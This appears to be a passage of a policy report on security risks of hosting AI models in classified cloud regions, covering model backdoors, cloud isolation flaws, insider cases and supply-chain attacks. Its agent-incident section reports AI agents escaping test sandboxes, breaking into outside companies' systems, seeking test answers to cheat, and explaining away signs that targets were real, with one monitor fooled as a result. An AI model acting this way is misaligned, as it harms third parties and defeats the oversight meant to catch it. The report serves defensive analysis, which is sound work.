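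Fingerprints also change with every legitimate update, and a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was a repair or sabotage. The agency must test each new version again or accept it on the developer's word. It also needs separate fingerprints for the standing instructions, the safety filter and the serving software, some of which attestation can provide.

### From test models to a classified region

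A frontier model is almost certainly much larger than the 13-billion-parameter models in the pretraining experiments. The number of documents needed stayed almost constant as model size increased about 22-fold, which is good reason to expect that size alone will not protect a larger model. This result is weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough, particularly for a complicated behaviour that has to survive months of further training.

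These detection rates could be too high or too low for real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that deliberate fine-tuning on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually. A more capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well during it. But a developer has training records, as well as more time and better tools than most of these auditors had. None of the experiments estimates how likely it is that a model now in government use has a backdoor.

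A classified region makes some triggers harder to use because an outsider cannot type a phrase into an isolated system, though the phrase could still arrive in a document that an analyst loads. Other hidden behaviours need no message from an attacker. The secret loyalties responded to a type of conversation, and a backdoor could similarly respond to mentions of a country or weapon that analysts routinely discuss.

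This makes realistic test material especially important. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models behaved almost normally on most work unrelated to Anthropic, and the team concluded that such models would be hard to tell from honest ones without data from the right setting. Anthropic could use records of its own staff's coding work. An intelligence agency's equivalent records are classified, so the developer's ordinary auditors cannot use them. Cleared auditors would have to repeat the tests inside the region, and to do them well they would need more access to the model than a chat window provides.

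## Isolation failures found in working clouds

Most of the experiments described so far used machines and models that researchers had set up for the purpose. Researchers have also found ways to cross the boundary between customers in commercial clouds, and in software that many clouds run. In 2026, AI models began finding large numbers of these flaws. In several tests that year, AI agents also broke into outside companies' systems, though nobody had intended them to.

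### An old processor flaw on Google's and Amazon's clouds

In 2025 the VUSec group in Amsterdam showed that one Google Cloud customer could read secrets from another customer's virtual machine. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues describe the attack, L1TF Reloaded, in *Rain* (2026). The attack combines two flaws in speculative execution that researchers reported in January 2018. Cloud companies had long since blocked the known ways of exploiting them, but on older processors the software fixes left the underlying flaws in place.

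On Google Cloud, VUSec could see which other customers were on the same machine and which programs they were running. The group also obtained a web server's secret key, which is enough to compromise the website completely. Getting the key took 15 hours on average while other work was running on the machine. According to the programme of WHY2025, the hacker camp where VUSec announced the attack, the team had no detailed knowledge of either machine and never contacted the victim's server.

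On Amazon's cloud, the attack exposed only non-sensitive data belonging to the host machine, according to SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*. VUSec concluded in its disclosure report that customer data was at direct risk on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's.

Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that both companies patched their hypervisors and planned further improvements. Google also paid the team $151,515, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. No attacker is publicly known to have used the method, but an attack would probably leave little trace for the victim to find.

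Before this, nobody had reported a realistic attack of this type on a real cloud, and many people assumed such attacks were impractical. The result also shows a limit of checking known flaws one at a time. A reviewer in 2024 would have found the standard fixes for both flaws in place on these clouds, even though customers' secrets were still at risk.

### Nvidia's container software

Many AI services run their customers' programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Unlike a virtual machine, it shares an operating system with the other containers on the same host. Many commercial AI services depend on the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs.

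In 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes an exploit that takes three lines of code and gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. An attacker with that control could reach everything on the machine, including other customers' data and models. Nvidia's notice, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering among the possible results, so the flaw threatened the integrity of models as well as their secrecy. Unlike a side channel, it could also have let an attacker copy a model's weights quickly.

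Wiz demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Nvidia then released a patch and notified its customers. Every earlier version of the toolkit had the flaw. No misuse of it is publicly known.

The contest showed that the flaw was real, but not how many cloud customers it exposed, which depended on each provider's design. If a provider gave each customer a separate virtual machine and ran containers only inside it, an escape would have reached only that customer's own work. A malicious customer could have reached all the others on the same host if the provider relied on containers alone. An agency can ask its provider which design it uses.

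### Flaws that AI models find

An attack like L1TF Reloaded takes rare expertise, and AI models are starting to supply some of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a program and its source code in an isolated container and asking it to find a security flaw. The model reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Human experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

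One flaw was in a production virtual machine monitor, a part of the hypervisor that helps keep virtual machines apart. Its developers wrote it in a language designed to prevent memory errors, but such languages allow exceptions for code that deals directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of these exceptions. It let a malicious virtual machine write to the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host, but Mythos Preview did not manage to turn it into a working break-in. Anthropic did not name the program because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw.

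On the same day, Amazon published a fix for a similar flaw in Firecracker, its open-source software for separating many customers' workloads. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) thanks Anthropic for reporting it. A user with full control of a virtual machine could have crashed Firecracker and, under further conditions, might have run code on the host. The flaw was in an optional feature that is off by default, and AWS said it affected none of its own services. This may be the flaw in Anthropic's post, since the descriptions are alike, but neither company links them. Anthropic also called its flaw unpatched on the day AWS released the fix.

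AWS also told anyone who had built their own software from Firecracker's code to make sure it included the fix. A classified region that copies a commercial cloud has the same problem, because a fix to the original doesn't protect the copy until someone updates it.

Mythos Preview improved more at turning flaws into working attacks than at finding them. Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, and it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete working attack the next morning.

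Mythos Preview found several flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but defences stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It was more successful from inside a machine, where in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary Linux user full control.

Anthropic concludes that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker against attackers with AI. Attacks such as L1TF Reloaded have been rare partly because they are slow, unreliable and hard to build. Mythos Preview's published results mostly concern ordinary programming errors, so they do not establish that a model could build such an attack. But the difficulty of these attacks now seems a poor reason to leave a known processor flaw only partly fixed.

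Cloud operators can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run. Repair was the bottleneck in April 2026, when developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

### Why an agent is both a workload and a possible attacker

An AI agent in a cloud runs inside a virtual machine or container, like any other customer's program. It can write and run code, and it often holds passwords for the services it needs. VUSec researchers, quoted by SC Media, point out that cloud companies' business is to "provide remote code execution as a service", which means letting strangers pay to run any program they like. An agent therefore starts with all the access a hostile customer would have.

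An AI agent may look for a way around a barrier that blocks its task, even if its owner, unlike a hostile customer, intends no harm. The cloud operator sees the agent as a legitimate customer's workload.

This changes the tenant risk in a classified region. Most of the attacks between tenants described earlier would need a spy or malicious code inside the region. But an honest agency could introduce a possible attacker by running a capable AI agent, and the clearances of the staff who started the agent would not assure other tenants that it was safe.

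### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious public case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

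In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents got round its controls and reached the public internet from 8 July. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Another agent took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, an AI cloud company. By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

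The agents reached both Hugging Face and the Modal application over the internet. OpenAI does not report that any agent broke through a hypervisor into a neighbouring customer's virtual machine. The failures were in the sandbox, the network controls around it, and a software service that many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared. An agency should therefore examine any internal service that workloads with different owners share, as well as the hypervisor.

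Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the model, which Hugging Face did not know. An alert led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July, and OpenAI linked them to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June security staff traced suspicious network activity to the same type of test but advised that the testing could continue.

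Agents looked elsewhere for answers to the test, apparently trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was clearly unethical.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models on its site. When it disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was involved. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts. Commercial AI models refused to analyse records of the attack, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. It advises other organisations to have such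 a model ready in advance. This is sensible advice for a classified region, which cannot send its records to an outside service.

OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes and restricted their internet access. It designed the new controls so that compromising one service should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

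### Claude and the open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The search found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six runs, which made up three incidents. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. In all four, an outside partner had built the test environment, and Claude had internet access because of a configuration mistake, although it had been told that it had none.

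| Model | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and took credentials and user data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
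| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

These models did not have to break through any barrier, so the incidents are evidence about configuration and behaviour rather than the strength of sandboxes. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable rate because the first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

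In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

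Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. The riskiest tests now run under stronger isolation, and Anthropic has its own models try to break out of its sandboxes so it can fix any weaknesses they find. Partners should confirm that an environment is sealed before each test and check that the task can be solved. A review of recent tests in Anthropic's own sandboxes found several configuration mistakes but no case in which a model broke through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach.

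Monitoring can miss this behaviour, which matters for any agency hoping to rely on it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true.

Further, milder cases came to light in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for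 its internal evaluations.

All the serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, with safeguards reduced and models instructed to break into something. The danger should be much lower in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. But Anthropic already supplies Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards to some partners, and an agency that routinely used such a model for hacking would be running it under conditions close to those of the tests.

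An air gap would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face and the other outside companies, but it would not separate an agent from other agencies' systems in the same cloud region, where a configuration mistake could also leave a path open to them.

### Why classified regions have no comparable record

Almost all the public evidence comes from commercial clouds because anyone can open an account there. Google and Amazon helped VUSec with its research, and the group warns against concluding that the two companies' security was poor. It believes cloud companies with closed security policies put their customers at more risk. The number of published flaws therefore depends partly on how many people are looking and how willing a company is to let them.

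Outside researchers cannot rent a machine in a classified region, and governments rarely publish the results of their own tests, so the lack of published flaws is almost no evidence of how secure those regions are. Outsiders also cannot assume that every flaw found in commercial clouds exists in classified regions, because a region may use different processors, reserve whole servers for one agency or already have the fix.

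Each repaired flaw is evidence that the cloud was vulnerable and that its provider could fix it. The weakness behind L1TF Reloaded lasted for more than seven years after researchers first reported its components, but Google and Amazon fixed it once someone showed them the attack. The lack of known misuse is harder to interpret, because victims may not notice a break-in. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, Anthropic had reached two, and neither had noticed that Claude had broken in.

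## Incidents involving cloud staff, contractors and stolen credentials

People who work for a cloud company or its suppliers already have access through their jobs, so they rarely need to break through a hypervisor. An outsider can gain similar access by stealing a password or key that the company's systems accept. Court records, an official review and news investigations describe five such cases in some detail, none of which took place in a classified region.

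### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

The Pentagon required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft's engineers in China therefore worked through "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer filed a request for a job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall. An escort took up the request, met the engineer on a conference call, and copied the commands the engineer sent into the government's cloud.

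The escorts had access to the systems but did not understand the work as fully as the engineers did. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The advertisement called technical skills "highly preferred", but the main requirement was a secret-level clearance. Its team of about 50 escorts dealt with Microsoft's China-based staff hundreds of times a month. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not recognise a malicious program with a harmless name. But he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that an escort at least provided "a recording and a witness".

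Microsoft adopted the arrangement because it wanted the government's cloud business but relied on a global workforce. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and he called escorts "the path of least resistance". Federal guidelines already allowed escorts for uncleared technicians working in government buildings, but required the escorts to be technically qualified. A former Microsoft employee who worked on security strategy recalled opposing the plan as too risky. Crowley did not remember that discussion.

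The escorts worked on unclassified systems at IL4 and IL5, where some of the data directly supports military operations. DISA confirmed their use only "in select unclassified environments". Microsoft also used China-based staff to maintain cloud systems for the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". It said it trained the escorts, reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox and checked code automatically for flaws. DISA likewise said that the outside experts only advised authorised administrators. The escorts did type the commands, but an escort who enters a command without understanding it gives the engineer who wrote it much of the power of direct access. The engineers also learned details of how the government's cloud worked, which could help a hacker even if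 no command was malicious.

As of September 2025, nobody had publicly shown that an engineer stole data or planted malicious code through this route. This is only mildly reassuring, because the escorts were poorly placed to notice a theft, though Microsoft did keep audit logs. The escort at Insight Global expected someone to catch a malicious update eventually, but did not know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

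The government had several chances to discover the arrangement earlier. Microsoft says it described the escorts in its applications for government approval, but ProPublica found that the security plans Microsoft gave the Pentagon left out key details. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and referred the matter to the agency's management. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the escorts and probably should have.

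### The Pentagon's new rules

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud systems, and later suggested that it would do the same for other departments. In August, ProPublica reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit and an investigation. The letter was a warning, one step below the kind of notice that can end a contract. The investigation was meant to find out, among other things, whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about".

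The Pentagon changed its cloud rules in September. ProPublica lists three main requirements:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system or code they give access to.
- Companies must keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer and the engineer's country, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

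The new rules still allow foreign engineers, although Hegseth had written in July that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain the department's systems. Microsoft also has staff in India and the European Union who do such work, and the rules do not bar them as a group.

The requirement for qualified escorts addresses the most obvious weakness, but it will cost more, since people who can judge an engineer's commands are harder to find than people with a clearance. Even a skilled escort may miss a carefully disguised change, and logs matter more in those cases. Investigators can use them to trace the change to a named person, though usually after it has taken effect.

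### The stolen signing key

The escort arrangement gave people without clearances one way to influence a government cloud. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to gain access to officials' email. No one has identified an insider who helped them.

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small file that works as a temporary pass, and signs it with a secret key. The provider's email service and other programs accept any token with a valid signature without requiring the password again. Someone who steals the key can therefore create tokens for other people's accounts, which normally only the provider can do.

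The hackers read the email of the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and others who worked on national security, according to ProPublica. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major cyber incidents, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims.

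Several of Microsoft's controls had failed. The company had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had not yet automated the process. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal email, but a software flaw let it sign passes for government and business accounts too. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked.

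The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began, when its security staff noticed unusual access to mailboxes. They could see it because the department paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft's standard service provided. Microsoft later gave customers more of these logs at no extra charge. When the board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

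Vetting an operator's employees does little to stop attacks that use a stolen signing key, because the thief doesn't need to be an employee. An air gap would stop a hacker on the internet from presenting forged credentials to a classified region, but if the region's own signing key leaked, someone already inside could still use forged credentials there. The region's security therefore depends on where the operator stores that key, how often it replaces the key and who can copy it.

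The board's review did not mention digital escorts. Sherman and Harry Coker, a former national cyber director, served on the board and told ProPublica they did not recall the board discussing the escorts. Nothing published connects the escorts to the email theft. The Trump administration has since disbanded the board.

### A Google engineer's uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, which also serve cloud customers. His job gave him authorised access to confidential designs.

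He began uploading those designs to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the evidence at trial covered more than two thousand pages. Those pages described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights or customers' data.

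Google had most of the safeguards that security specialists recommend. It limited the files to staff who needed them, monitored transfers out of its network and compared employees' login locations with their door records. According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the material into new documents before transferring it. The transfer was probably also too small to attract attention, since two thousand pages take up little storage space.

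Google's monitoring did detect later uploads that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's information. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office so that he appeared to be in the United States.

Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The records had existed for up to 19 months, but nobody had connected them with a theft. The Justice Department also says that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after Google first questioned him. Google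 had apparently relied on his signed statement, although a search of its logs would have exposed him.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the theft convictions stand because that offence requires no link to a foreign state. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised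 release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The case is still good evidence that a trusted engineer can take valuable AI secrets from a hyperscaler without being detected quickly. It is no longer evidence of an insider working for a foreign state, although the Justice Department's January announcement describes it that way.

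### The deleted databases at Opexus

Opexus, a Washington company, supplies software that federal agencies use for audits, investigations and public records requests. It serves more than 45 agencies and hosts data for some of them. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack a government computer and had served prison sentences.

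The brothers' work gave them access to agencies' documents and databases. On 1 February 2025, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination. He gave it to Muneeb, and it was later used to break into that person's email, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Opexus fired both men during an online meeting on 18 February. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information.

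Opexus had not cut off the brothers' access before telling them that they had lost their jobs. Muneeb was still connected during the meeting, and more than an hour afterwards he copied 1,805 files to a USB drive, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation. Some agencies lost several days' worth of records requests from the public. Hardware that hides a tenant's memory from the cloud operator would not have helped, because the brothers used the ordinary access of the people who ran the application.

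The company had also failed to discover the brothers' past. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company said it had run seven-year background checks, which it called consistent with prevailing standards. A seven-year check in 2023 reaches back only to 2016, a year after the guilty pleas. An internet search for either name would have turned up news coverage of the case. Opexus has since extended the standard check to ten years and added other safeguards. A ten-year check would have been enough in 2023 and 2024, but if the period runs from the date of conviction, it would miss the same record for someone hired in late 2026.

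The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an Opexus customer, eventually found the convictions. When Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the FDIC's inspector general, the FDIC ran its own background check and warned Opexus about both brothers. Opexus then had good reason to dismiss them, but the dismissal prompted the most destructive part of the case. An employer that has identified an insider risk needs to withdraw access before the dismissal meeting.

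Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The department's case page lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without specifying which brother it is for.

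Opexus is far smaller than a hyperscaler and its systems were not classified, but agencies that buy finished software have to trust the staff of such suppliers too. The Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* notes that Opexus also held a federal cloud certification that requires personnel screening.

### Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

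Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The group also had to find the model. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. If that account is right, weaknesses at two suppliers contributed to the breach. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames the decision to restrict the model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. The contractor's login was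 genuine, so the control that apparently failed was the one meant to limit which models it could reach.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg about the access and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. The group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It does not appear to have published the results of the investigation.

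The group could question the model and read its answers. None of the reports suggests that the group copied the weights, altered the model or saw other customers' data. The harm in such a case comes from what the model can do for people its developer meant to exclude. A government could face the same problem if someone unauthorised used a contractor's login to reach a restricted model on one of its networks, and every question would appear to come from an authorised user.

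### The cases that nobody counts

These five cases are public because someone noticed a problem and then someone disclosed it. Reporters or customers, not the responsible company's own monitoring, uncovered four of them.

| Case | What brought it to light | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Digital escorts | A news investigation | Nearly ten years |
| Microsoft's signing key | The State Department's logs | About a month |
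| Ding's main uploads | News of his investor presentation, then a search of Google's logs | 19 months from the first upload |
| The Akhters' criminal records | The FDIC's background check | About a year after Opexus hired them |
| Mythos Preview | A person who spoke to Bloomberg | About two weeks |

Agencies could hardly overlook the deletion of 96 databases, because their software stopped working. If the Akhters had only read the files, there would have been no outage. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent angry or careless insiders relative to the patient ones a foreign intelligence service would want.

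Investigators can also miss part of what happened. Mandiant, the security firm hired to examine the Opexus breach, counted more than 30 destroyed databases and found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond that incident. Prosecutors later put the number at about 96 and showed that the brothers had stolen a password more than two weeks earlier. Opexus told customers there was no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant had found the 1,805 copied files. Customers who relied on that message would have recorded the incident as an outage rather than a theft.

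The number of known cases is therefore a minimum. It cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody publishes how many people hold similar access or how many companies have looked for abuse. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between cloud companies. Two of the five cases involve Microsoft, but Amazon and Google declined to comment when ProPublica asked whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond. It is also unclear how serious the hidden cases are on average, since companies may deal quietly with many small violations that would never interest a reporter or prosecutor.

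None of the five incidents is a confirmed case of a hyperscaler's employee stealing a government customer's secrets. Ding took his employer's designs, the Akhters worked for a smaller contractor, and the people who used the signing key were outsiders. Theft by a hyperscaler's employee is the greatest concern for a classified region, but it would also be among the least likely to become public, because the agency would have reason to keep the breach secret and prosecutors might avoid a trial that exposed the stolen information.

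## Supply-chain compromises on record

A classified region has no connection to the internet, but almost everything in it comes from outside. Cloud companies write its software, chip makers supply its processors, and AI developers train its models in their own data centres. Someone then carries each new version across the boundary. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these products before it arrives and the agency or its cloud operator installs it, so the attacker does not have to break into the region.

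### SolarWinds and the signed update

The best-known compromise reached US agencies in 2020 through Orion, a program that thousands of organisations used to monitor their networks. Hackers had entered the systems of its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, by September 2019. They altered the build process, which turns source code into a finished product, so that it added malicious code to Orion. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its own key and sent them out between March and June 2020, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

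Fewer than 18,000 customers installed an altered update. The malicious code waited for up to two weeks, then contacted an internet server for instructions. The hackers followed up on only a small share of these installations. In February 2021 the White House said they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and two months later it blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Justice Department, one of the nine agencies, said it had no indication that the hackers had affected any classified systems.

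In December 2020, about nine months after the first altered SolarWinds update went out, the security company FireEye discovered the tampering while investigating a breach of its own network. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) immediately ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected versions. SolarWinds later began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that tampering in one should show up as a difference.

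### Two compromises of LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives an organisation one connection to many AI models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and any the organisation runs itself. It often holds the organisation's keys to all of them.

On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. They were designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them to an outside server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes it to Trivy, which had exposed a token that allowed the attackers to publish.

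A user discovered the problem when a computer with 48 gigabytes of memory slowed almost to a halt. InfoQ (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the package about 40 minutes after the user's report. The maintainers say the versions were available for 40 minutes in total, but NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine three hours after the upload. Despite their shorter estimate, the maintainers told anyone who had installed LiteLLM from PyPI in the roughly five hours after the upload to check for infection. By the end of that period, the maintainers and PyPI had deleted both versions, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

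The malicious versions could also reach people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because other AI programs install it automatically as a component. Users of the official container image were safe because it specified the exact version of each component instead of fetching the newest. The maintainers replaced their credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and compared earlier releases with the source code. They also set up a new release process with isolated environments and began signing their container images.

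On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had left in a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three access tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. An approval step gives little protection when the attacker also controls the approver's account.

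LiteLLM 1.107.0 stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and that infected container images remained available for almost an hour longer. The official image had been safe in March, but in October it was infected too. Customers using the private enterprise release were not affected. The maintainers withdrew the infected release, replaced their signing key and corrected some of their first explanations, which were wrong or incomplete.

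Attackers also target AI developers' own packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, LiteLLM told its users at the time. The packages included one that programmers use to connect to models from the French developer Mistral AI.

Accounts of both LiteLLM attacks describe stolen credentials, not altered model answers. But a program that relays every question and answer could also read or change them, so an agency that uses one has to trust it almost as much as the model.

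### Hardware from China

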